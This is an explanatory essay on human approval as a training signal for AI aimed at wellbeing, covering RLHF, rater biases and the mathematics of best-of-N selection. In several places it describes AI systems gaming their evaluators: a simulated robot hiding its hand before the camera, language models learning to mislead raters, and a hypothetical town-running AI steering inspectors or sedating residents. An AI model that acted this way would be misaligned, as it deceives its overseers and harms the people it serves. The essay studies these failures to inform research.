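# Human approval as a judge of whether outcomes are good for people

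## Human judges in place of a wellbeing classifier

Human approval is one of the main signals that developers use to train and check artificial intelligence. People judge what a system produces, and the system then produces more of what they liked. This method suits goals that nobody can write down exactly, such as human wellbeing. But people can approve of an outcome that is bad for those who live in it. This matters most when a system is powerful enough to shape both people's lives and what the judges see of them.

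Several groups now want AI to aim directly at wellbeing. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan and Teubner, 2026) proposes human flourishing as a primary success criterion for AI, but does not offer its measure as a ready-made reward function, a formula that a system could maximise. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for systems that support flourishing while users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term wellbeing instead of the user's approval of the next reply. All of these proposals need some way to tell whether a person's life is going well.

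### The trouble with a classifier

A wellbeing classifier is a model that scores how well people's lives are going. Developers collect examples, label them good or bad, train the model to reproduce the labels, and then have a more powerful system try to raise the score. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an early version in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and more intelligent machines would then use the result as their built-in values.

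Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, objected that labelled examples leave the concept of happiness badly underdetermined. Suppose a system is trained on pictures of human smiles labelled "happy" and pictures of frowns, cats and boats labelled "not happy". Later it becomes able to make things that no one photographed, such as smiling faces the size of molecules. A rule that counts only human smiles and a rule that also counts the tiny faces both fit the training set, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. The number of such rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort those forms into "happy" and "not happy".

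Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly miss a distinction that any human can draw. But a system that can tell two things apart won't necessarily classify them correctly. A very capable system can easily tell a molecular smiley face from a person's smile, and may still have learned a rule that counts both as smiles.

The example is extreme, and a classifier trained on modern data might well get it right, but the same thing can happen in more ordinary cases. In ordinary towns, people who sleep regularly and seldom complain to the council are probably doing better than average, so a classifier could learn to score both facts highly. A system that maximises the score could then put sedatives in the water and close the complaints office. Hand-written scores have the same weakness. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) includes a rubric for grading AI answers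 that gives a weight of 1 to considering long-term effects and a weight of 3 to referring to any principle of the relevant part of flourishing. Those weights may be reasonable for comparing chatbots, but a model trained to maximise the rubric score would gain three times as much from naming a principle as from considering long-term effects.

### Why people look like the remedy

A person shown the molecular face knows at once that it is not what anyone meant. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the judgement draws on everything the person cares about, including concerns that never came up while they were labelling photographs. Technology also keeps producing cases that call for fresh moral thought. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help anyone decide whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, but people can argue such a case through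 when it arises. They also know from experience what boredom and grief are like, and they can notice things no one thought to list, such as that the children in a town never play outside.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The robot learned from about 900 comparisons between pairs of short clips, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the task, which produced a clumsier backflip.

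Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, made the general case in the Arbital essay *Approval directed agents*. His agent takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly. Nobody has to decide in advance what the agent should want in unforeseen situations, since the overseer's opinion covers them as they arise. Mistakes should also do less damage, because a careless overseer gets a lacklustre agent, whereas a badly specified goal can produce one that works against its users. Christiano's overseer judges as they would after thinking at length, which is an idealisation with its own problems. He also concedes that an overseer might rate some actions highly because they do not understand them, and that an agent maximising approval might find and take those actions.

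In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced his fixed recogniser of happiness with one that keeps learning, using human agreement as reinforcement. Yudkowsky argued in an emailed reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that this changed nothing important, because the system might make tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiling faces.

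That objection is a good one against a machine that learns for itself what counts as human agreement. It is much weaker when known, living people cast votes that no one can counterfeit. A system can then win approval only through what those people see and how they judge it.

### The town and its panel

Imagine an AI system that runs a town of twenty thousand people. It allocates housing, staffs the clinics, plans the schools and buses, and is responsible for keeping the residents well. Its designers do not trust a classifier to detect whether it succeeds, so once a year a panel of twelve outsiders spends a week in the town. They read the system's reports, go on tours, interview residents, and then approve or reject what they have seen.

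The loop begins with an outcome, in this case a year in the lives of twenty thousand people, including the nights. The panel judges that outcome from a presentation of it, which consists of a few hundred pages, some streets and perhaps forty conversations. The judgement is then used for selection (the system drafts many plans and keeps the one the panel likes best) or for training (the verdicts adjust the system itself). Both make whatever pleased the panel more common, and choosing the most approved outcome can favour cases where the panel is wrong.

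The system can improve the presentation by improving the town or by choosing the route of the tour. Choosing the route requires no ill will, only pressure towards a better verdict. In a small example from OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. Because the researchers had spotted the trick, they could fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. In the discussion under Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the researcher Carl Shulman quotes Christiano's reason to expect more of this from stronger systems: a desirable picture is easier to produce than a desirable world, because far fewer constraints apply to what reaches the sensors than to the world itself.

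*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses training on the judgements of raters who see only part of what happens. Suppose this training yields a policy (a way of behaving) that looks as good as possible to the raters but is not the best, while the best policy looks worse to them. Compared with the best policy, the trained one must then show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better and the raters overestimate it more, as when a town keeps the panel away from its worst hospital ward. In "overjustification", it gives up real value to correct an impression that was too low, as when a town takes nurses off a good ward to show the panel round it.

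### How verdicts become training

The standard way to turn judgements into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed in 2017 that it could teach Atari games and simulated robot movement from the preferences of non-experts. It works in a cycle:

1. The system produces two results, and a rater says which is better.
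2. Developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgements, on many such comparisons.
3. The system practises against the reward model, and training strengthens whatever scores well.
4. Raters compare some of the new results, and the reward model learns from those too.

A reward model usually gives each result *x* a number *r(x)* and calculates the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%, and if *r(a)* is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Training picks the numbers that best fit the raters' choices, and the formula includes no measure of whether *a* was in fact better than *b*.

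A reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything a system does in training. The evaluator of the backflip spent less than an hour giving feedback, while the simulated robot went through about 70 hours of experience, so the reward model had to provide the feedback for nearly all of it. Chatbots learn in much the same way, from raters who compare two candidate answers. In the town, a reward model trained on the panel's past votes could score thousands of plans between visits.

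### True value, approval and predicted approval

Three quantities are now in play. The true value of an outcome, *V*, is how good it in fact is for the people who live in it, whatever anyone judges. Approval, *A*, is the judgement people give when they see it presented. Predicted approval, *R*, is the reward model's estimate of *A*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, draw the same distinction for answers and computer programs, where the true value is correctness. If all three are on one scale, the error in the training signal splits in two:

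*R − V = (R − A) + (A − V)*

More votes from the same panel, on the same kind of evidence, reduce the reward model's error in predicting the panel, but not the panel's own error in judging what is good for people. If the panel overrates towns with handsome lobbies, a better reward model will reproduce that bias more accurately.

With invented scores out of ten, three plans for the town's care home show how far the quantities can diverge:

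| Plan for the care home | True value | Panel's approval | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More night staff, same building | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Same staff, new lobby and garden | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Same staff, a choir that greets visitors | 4 | 7 | 9 |

A system that maximises the reward model's score hires the choir. A panel choosing for itself would build the garden, but more night staff would be best for the people in the beds. If the panel approves the choir and it leaves those people badly off, the approval is a false positive.

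Wen and colleagues measured distances of this kind for computer programs. Their human judges relied mostly on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers built a training signal that accepted any program passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This signal predicted the human verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49, and nearly as well as one human's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

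They could calculate that last figure because each programming problem came with a fuller set of tests, written by people who had no time limit. There is no comparable set of correct verdicts for checking a panel's judgments about a town, although better evidence about how its people fared may be available years later.

### Three kinds of rater

Who gives the approval also matters. A paid annotator judges short items, usually under a time limit, and has no stake in them. Wen and colleagues hired readers through the freelance site Upwork, gave them three minutes for a question about a long passage, and paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Paying more for correct verdicts rewards care, but the employer must already know the right answer. In the town example, the equivalent would be a contractor in another country who compares two summaries of the town's housing policy.

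Users rate what happens to them. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type in a request, see replies from two models and pick the better one. A resident of the town might press a button to rate a visit to the clinic on the way out. The resident knows better than anyone else how the visit felt. But Anderson and colleagues point out that users give such ratings at the end of the exchange, while many effects come weeks later, and that the ratings leave out effects on other people. People can also feel bad during something that benefits them, such as a hard training session, or enjoy something that harms them, such as a cigarette.

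The panel members are inspectors who judge other people's lives. They can compare towns and ask about residents whom nobody consults. But they depend on the presentation more than residents do, and they leave after a week, so they don't have to live with the conditions they judge. Because raters' positions differ so much, results about one kind of rater do not necessarily apply to another, and a study of annotators marking chatbot answers is indirect evidence about a panel inspecting a town.

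### What "good for people" means

*AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster, proposes that a set of a person's values is a good target for an AI system only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for that person. This test is easy to adapt to approval, but applying it requires a view of what makes a life good. Philosophers usually sort these views into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out.

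Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right, the residents' wellbeing depends on how they feel from hour to hour. The panel can't observe this directly and has to infer it from the residents' faces and answers. It could therefore approve of a town that is a bad place to live, because people there have learned to be cheerful in front of visitors but are wretched for the rest of the year.

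On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. These theories give the strongest support for using approval, especially when the judges are the residents, since people who approve of their lives presumably want much of what they have. But defenders have had to refine the view. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy at no cost. If we simply count satisfied desires, the addict's life is a good one, yet hardly anyone would choose it. In another case, an orphan raised as a monk turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. If what matters is what people would want with full information, the contented answers of residents who have never seen another town are weak evidence that their lives are going well.

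Objective-list theories name things that are good for people beyond pleasure and satisfied desire, such as knowledge and friendship. The best-known related argument is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users the experiences they value most, for life, without their ever finding out that none of it is real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, and many people agree, although hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable. If Nozick is right, life in a town whose residents believe comforting falsehoods about their friends or work is worse for them than it feels. They cannot report the loss in an interview because they do not know about it.

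John Stuart Mill wanted to rank pleasures by quality, and he left the ranking to "competent judges", people who had experienced both of the pleasures being compared. This requirement is sensible but hard to meet for the town, because the panel has never lived there and many residents have never lived anywhere else.

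## How well people judge whether a life is going well

The panel members have never lived in the town, so they have to imagine what life there is like. Psychologists have tested this kind of imagining for decades. They ask people to predict how someone else feels, or how they themselves would feel in new circumstances, and compare the answers with reports from people in those circumstances. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but often misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

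### The focusing illusion

For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others estimated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Everyone also rated eleven aspects of life, such as job prospects, safety and winter weather.

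Students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, with a gap of 0.01 points after adjustment for demographic differences. Yet both groups expected Californians to be happier, the Midwesterners by 0.57 points and the Californians by 0.64. They were right about the weather, since Californians were about 4 points more satisfied with their winters, but they wrongly assumed that this would make much difference to satisfaction with life as a whole. They also expected Californians to be much happier with their cultural opportunities, but the students' own reports showed almost no difference.

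Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which people judging a whole give too much weight to the part they are attending to. A Midwesterner comparing the two regions thinks about the climate because it is an obvious difference between them. A student in Los Angeles considering her own life thinks about exams, money and friends. The order of questions can produce the same effect. In an earlier study they cite, the correlation between students' happiness and the number of dates they had been on in the past month was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.66 when the question about dates came first.

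Inspectors are especially prone to this illusion because they look for differences between places. In another study, described by the Happier Lives Institute, students were about to spend three years in randomly assigned dormitories. They expected the buildings to affect their happiness more than the social life would, although when asked directly they said social life mattered more. The buildings varied much more between dormitories than the social life did. A panel comparing towns could easily give new housing too much weight in the same way.

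### Predicting how long feelings last

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be at various times after getting tenure (a permanent post) or being refused it. They compared these predictions with reports from 67 people who had already been through the decision. Both groups rated happiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

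| Time and outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, got tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Years 1–5, refused tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years 6–10, got tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Years 6–10, refused tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

Assistant professors in one study expected that being denied tenure would make them unhappy for years, but people who had been denied it in the past five years were much happier than the assistant professors had predicted. The predictions for later years were about right. However, only seven people in the study had been denied tenure recently, and those who would have minded most may have worked hardest to avoid it.

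A study of an election for governor of Texas avoided that second problem, because the same 25 voters predicted their feelings and later reported them. Supporters of the losing candidate expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07 a month after a defeat, but it rose to 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, who had not yet taken office.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that people have many ways of softening bad news, such as deciding that they never really wanted the job, but do not foresee using them. They call this failure "immune neglect", by analogy with the body's immune system. Their explanation fits the finding that people in these studies overestimated the effects of bad events much more consistently than those of good ones.

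Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that some of the error in predicting feelings comes from how researchers ask. Someone who has just imagined an election defeat may take "how happy will you feel in general?" to mean "how happy will you feel when you think about the defeat?" Researchers later ask about general happiness without mentioning the election. In Levine and colleagues' studies of the 2008 US presidential election and of exam grades, people accurately predicted their feelings about the event itself but overestimated its effect on how they felt in general. A clearer question reduced that error.

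Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that this work had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after the proposed corrections. The dispute has limited bearing on judging whole lives, because that requires estimating general happiness, and both sides find that people overestimate how much a single event will change it.

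### Life with a disability

In 1999 Albrecht and Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 people with physical disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* calls this the "disability paradox", because people without disabilities often assume such lives must be worse.

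Knowing someone with a condition seems to narrow the gap. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia guessed that bad moods were more common than good ones (43% against 32%). Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed that good moods were more common (53% against 20%).

Outsiders may underestimate how well a wheelchair user's life is going because they focus on the wheelchair and forget that its user spends most of the day thinking about other things and has had time to adapt. The two groups may also use the rating scale differently. In an example from *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, a person rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same chronic pain at 5 because they now compare it with the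 kidney stone. Patients may also put on a brave face for the people who look after them, or remember their good moments best.

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tried to separate these explanations. The study matched 49 kidney patients, who needed a machine to clean their blood three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times and asked them to rate their mood at that moment from −2 to +2. The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Healthy people who imagined being patients had predicted a mood of −0.4.

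The patients also overestimated how good their mood would have been if they had never been ill. They guessed an average of 1.2, well above what healthy people reported, so living with a condition evidently does not teach people what life without it is like.

Faulty memory has little effect on reports made in the moment, so this is strong evidence that outsiders misjudge dialysis. It doesn't fully rule out that patients use the scale differently, for example by calling a mood "slightly pleasant" that a healthy person would call neutral. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* concludes from other research that this cannot be the main explanation for the gap between patients and healthy people.

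In particular cases it can still be hard to tell how well people are judging their own lives. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients recovering from surgery whose ratings of their quality of life did not rise as they had expected. They may have hoped for too much, or raised their standards as they recovered. *A Matter of Taste?*, on people with the paralysing disease ALS who use feeding tubes, argues that people who rate their quality of life report the good things they still have and do not weigh them against the bad. If so, patients and outsiders are answering different questions when they rate the patients' quality of life.

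Outsiders overestimate some kinds of hardship but not others. The Happier Lives Institute reports that people adapt less to depression than to paraplegia, while respondents in one study predicted the opposite. In another study, charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate the importance of psychological needs, such as purpose, at 6.81 out of 10 and physical needs at 8.84. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5. A panel might therefore worry too much about residents in wheelchairs and too little about those with depression. Adaptation also doesn't show that conditions are acceptable, since people can get used to things nobody should have to put up with.

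### Experts rating AI answers

Raters of AI output usually have a smaller task than judging a whole life, but they may have to decide whether an answer would be good for the person who receives it. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together, going through the scales and practising. Each then scored every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 to 5 on eight factors such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

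The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from consistent differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters and other noise. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the value for all eight together was 0.269. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

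Interviews showed that much of the disagreement was principled. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI's role. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The stricter rater gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this more lenient rater gave a 4. The three raters also had different priorities. One looked first for danger, another asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third cared most about cultural context.

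The study shows that experts given the same instructions can still apply different standards, though a sample of three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how much the whole profession disagrees. The psychiatrists also pointed out that they could not see the user's circumstances or what happened to the user later, and more training in how to use the scales would not have given them that information.

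### Choice blindness

People may also be less attached to their choices than RLHF assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online and had each of them choose the better of two AI answers, 20 times. After ten of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was secretly the rejected one, under a heading that called it the participant's own choice. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did.

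Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier found it with swapped photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" by Lucifer's association with Venus, and rejected one stating that Lucifer is a planet. When shown the rejected answer as their own choice, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Not all of the other 91% of cases were like that. In 34.5% of the 200 cases, the written reason fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so the person still had some memory of it. Only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional annotation systems often show both. The experiment gives good grounds for distrusting the reasons raters give for their choices, but it is much weaker evidence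 that the choices themselves are arbitrary.

Wu then tested how unreliable choices would affect reward models, using a public set of 160,800 comparisons rather than the 50 participants' choices. Wu reversed some of the verdicts at random and trained a small and a larger reward model on the result. Reversing about 16% of the verdicts halved the average gap between the small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, reversing about 33% halved the gap.

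Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it ranks the preferred answer higher, and the damage barely affected this measure. Reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversals did far more harm when Wu concentrated them on close calls, where people are presumably least sure.

When half the verdicts were reversed, the comparisons contained no information about which answer people preferred. Choosing the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 candidates was then no better than choosing at random. But the highest score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen steady improvement.

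### What people's reports get right

People's reports about their lives have some value, though some psychologists have come close to dismissing them. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, notes that Kahneman considered judgements of life satisfaction unreliable and biased, and preferred to measure positive and negative feelings. One well-known reason for doubt was a study by Schwarz and Clore, in which people rated their lives 1.7 points lower on a ten-point scale on rainy days than on sunny ones. But Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published findings, describes later studies that failed to find the effect, including one of about a million people in the United States.

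Ratings also vary with things that plausibly matter. In Gilbert and colleagues' research, students in a close relationship were happier than single students, by about as much as the single students predicted. According to the Happier Lives Institute, people with chronic pain report lower life satisfaction than people with severe physical impairments, so adaptation does not return every rating to the same high level.

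A single question seems to do nearly as well as a longer questionnaire. Among the academics in the tenure study, answers to one question about happiness correlated at 0.86 with a set of items from a longer life-satisfaction questionnaire. Both measures are self-reports and could share a bias, but random answers would not agree so closely. For the town, this suggests that the panel should trust what residents say about their own days over its own guesses, as long as residents can speak freely.

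### Random error and shared error

Some errors also cancel when many people judge the same thing. Suppose that rater *i* gives an outcome the verdict

*Aᵢ = V + b + eᵢ*

Here *V* is the true value, *b* is an error that all the raters share, and *eᵢ* is rater *i*'s own random error, which is as likely to raise the rating as to lower it. Averaging the ratings of *n* independent raters leaves *b* unchanged but divides the typical random error by √*n*. If the random error in a single rating is typically 2 points on a ten-point scale, it is typically about 0.6 points in the average of 12 ratings and about 0.06 in the average of 1,200. If everyone overrates towns with new buildings by a point, the average of 1,200 ratings is also a point too high.

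Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised their reliability from 0.269 for a single rater to 0.525, and by the same formula the average of 30 similar raters would reach about 0.92. But this would mean only that another 30 psychiatrists would produce nearly the same average, which would still include any mistake common to the whole profession.

Jafari and colleagues add that when raters hold different principles, the average is a compromise that may match nobody's view. A rater who is merely strict causes less trouble, because being equally strict with two replies doesn't affect how that person compares them.

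Random errors in verdicts can also give a reward model a consistent bias. Wu found that the small model trained with half its verdicts reversed, which made them pure noise, tended to score longer answers higher.

The California study is a clear case of shared error. Students in both regions made nearly the same mistake despite living in very different climates, so asking more students would have measured the mistake more precisely without correcting it.

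A shared error, unlike a random one, is also predictable, so others can exploit it. Schkade and Kahneman point out that a politician can announce small initiatives with great fanfare and lead people to expect a real difference to their lives. They suspect that many messages urging people to change their car, clothes or hair colour work in a similar way. A planner who knows that visitors overrate new buildings can spend the town's money on buildings. An AI system could exploit such errors without knowing the psychology, because the panel's past verdicts would show which features raise approval.

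## Why choosing the most approved outcome selects the judges' errors

When a system drafts many plans for the town and keeps the one the panel likes best, plans that the panel overrates have an advantage over equally good plans that it judges correctly. Researchers call this selection procedure best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates. Developers use it with chatbots, usually with a reward model to score the candidates.

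As before, the approval that an outcome receives is its true value plus an error:

*A = V + e*

Here *e* includes both random and shared errors. It affects the choice only if it varies between outcomes, as when the judges overrate towns with new buildings. The outcome with the highest *A* may rank first because of a high *V*, a high *e* or some of each. How much each is likely to contribute depends on how common large errors are and which outcomes they affect.

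### Errors that have nothing to do with value

Suppose value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of outcomes then have a value between −2 and 2.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning outcome scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average the winner is worth about 2.3 and the panel overrates it by the same amount.

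Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are zero, the expected value of an outcome with score *A* is

*E[V | A] = A × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))*

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had three times the variance of the values, the winner of 1,000 would score about 6.5 but be worth only about 1.6.

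On average, the winner is worth less than the panel's rating of it but more than an outcome picked at random, which is worth 0. The winner's value also keeps rising as N grows. With equal variances, it is about 1.1 when N is 10, 1.8 when N is 100 and 2.7 when N is 10,000.

This effect is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an estimate that is right on average stops being so once people select the option with the best estimate. The panel can correct for this by halving every score, but the order stays the same, so the panel would choose the same plan and expect less of it.

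### A rare error that always wins

Now suppose the panel is almost perfect. Ordinary outcomes have normally distributed values, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the panel judges all of them correctly. But one outcome in 1,000 is a trap, which is worth −5 but which the panel scores above every ordinary outcome. If the panel compared two randomly chosen outcomes, it would prefer the better one about 99.8% of the time.

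The chance that N outcomes include no trap is 0.999^N. In that case the winner is the best ordinary outcome, whose average value *m* depends on N. Otherwise a trap wins. The expected value of the winner is therefore

*0.999^N × m − 5 × (1 − 0.999^N)*

| Outcomes compared (N) | Chance of no trap | Average value of the best ordinary outcome (*m*) | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.54 | 1.5 |
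| 100 | 90.5% | 2.51 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 3.24 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.85 | −5.0 |

For N = 1,000, the expected value is 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 5 = 1.19 − 3.16, or about −2.0. The expected value peaks at about 1.9 when the panel compares around 50 outcomes. It falls below zero at a little under 500 outcomes, and beyond that the panel would do better to choose at random.

The panel would have little warning of this. Its approval of the winner keeps rising as N grows. After comparing 100 plans, the panel would have a 90% chance of never having seen a trap, and its record so far would seem like a good reason to compare more.

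*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a judge is unreliable only about the top fraction *δ* of scores, the fault can shift the winner's expected value by at most the full range of values times 1 − (1 − *δ*)^N. That factor stays small until N is close to 1/*δ*, which is 1,000 in the example. The paper also points out that selection uses little of the scale. When N is 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, but a test of average accuracy mostly measures how the judge handles the other 99%.

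Having the panel score outcomes out of ten, or compressing extreme scores, would not help. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a bad outcome that the panel scores highest is chosen however small its lead.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The first example assumed that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when such errors are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. Incomes and financial returns are often modelled with heavy-tailed distributions.

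A score of 6 could come from a value of 3 and an error of 3, or from a value of 0 and an error of 6. If value and error are both normally distributed, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely, because one extreme draw is much less probable than two moderately high ones. If value is still normal but the probability density of large errors falls only as 1/*x*⁴, the all-error explanation is about 5.6 times as likely as the even split, and this ratio grows with the score. A very high score is then evidence of a very large error and almost no evidence about value.

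Kwa and colleagues prove this for outcomes whose approval exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the average value of those outcomes approaches the average of all outcomes as the threshold rises, so the benefit of selection shrinks to zero. If the errors instead have a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected outcomes grows without bound.

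Kwa and colleagues also examine a common safeguard in RLHF, which penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each output is before and after training. When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output that scores far too high. If one output in 100,000 scores a million points too high, it adds 10 points to the average. They show that the average score can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero and the outputs become no better.

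The result explains how independent errors can cancel the benefits of selection, but not how selection can do worse than chance. That requires the large errors to fall on bad outcomes, as they do in the trap example. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can do worse than chance even when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors vary most for the worst outcomes, the value of the chosen outcome eventually approaches that of the worst outcomes.

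Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with one or both models, and 16,000 pieces of chatbot text with one. The scores for the chatbot text looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, although nobody can check every possible text. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of value, and they suspect that a dependence between the two explains why strong selection has made results worse in experiments.

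### What selection does with reward models

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known of those experiments. Because human votes are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true scores. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the smaller models to choose the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell.

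A simple curve fitted the results:

*true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)*

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal errors could not produce such a fall, so something else must have been wrong with the smaller models' scores.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation for questions with right and wrong answers. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, because some wrong answers look terrible and others look superb. With few candidates, the higher average decides the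 contest. With many, the wider spread does. If both sets of scores are normal, the change comes at roughly

*N = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]*

where *μ* is an average score and *σ* a standard deviation. With an average lead of 1.5 points and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, wrong answers catch up at about 90 candidates. With a lead of 3 points they catch up at about 66 million. A moderately better judge can therefore be safe for a vastly larger search, but only if its rare errors follow the same bell curve as its common ones.

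Besides rising and then falling, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Declines were rare across 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all of them were in programming. That is encouraging, but the data had only 32 candidates per question, which would include a one-in-1,000 trap only about 3% of the time.

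In a separate test with 256 candidates per question, one reward model failed clearly when it saw the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The clear drop disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question should have been, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused the failure more than the missing information did.

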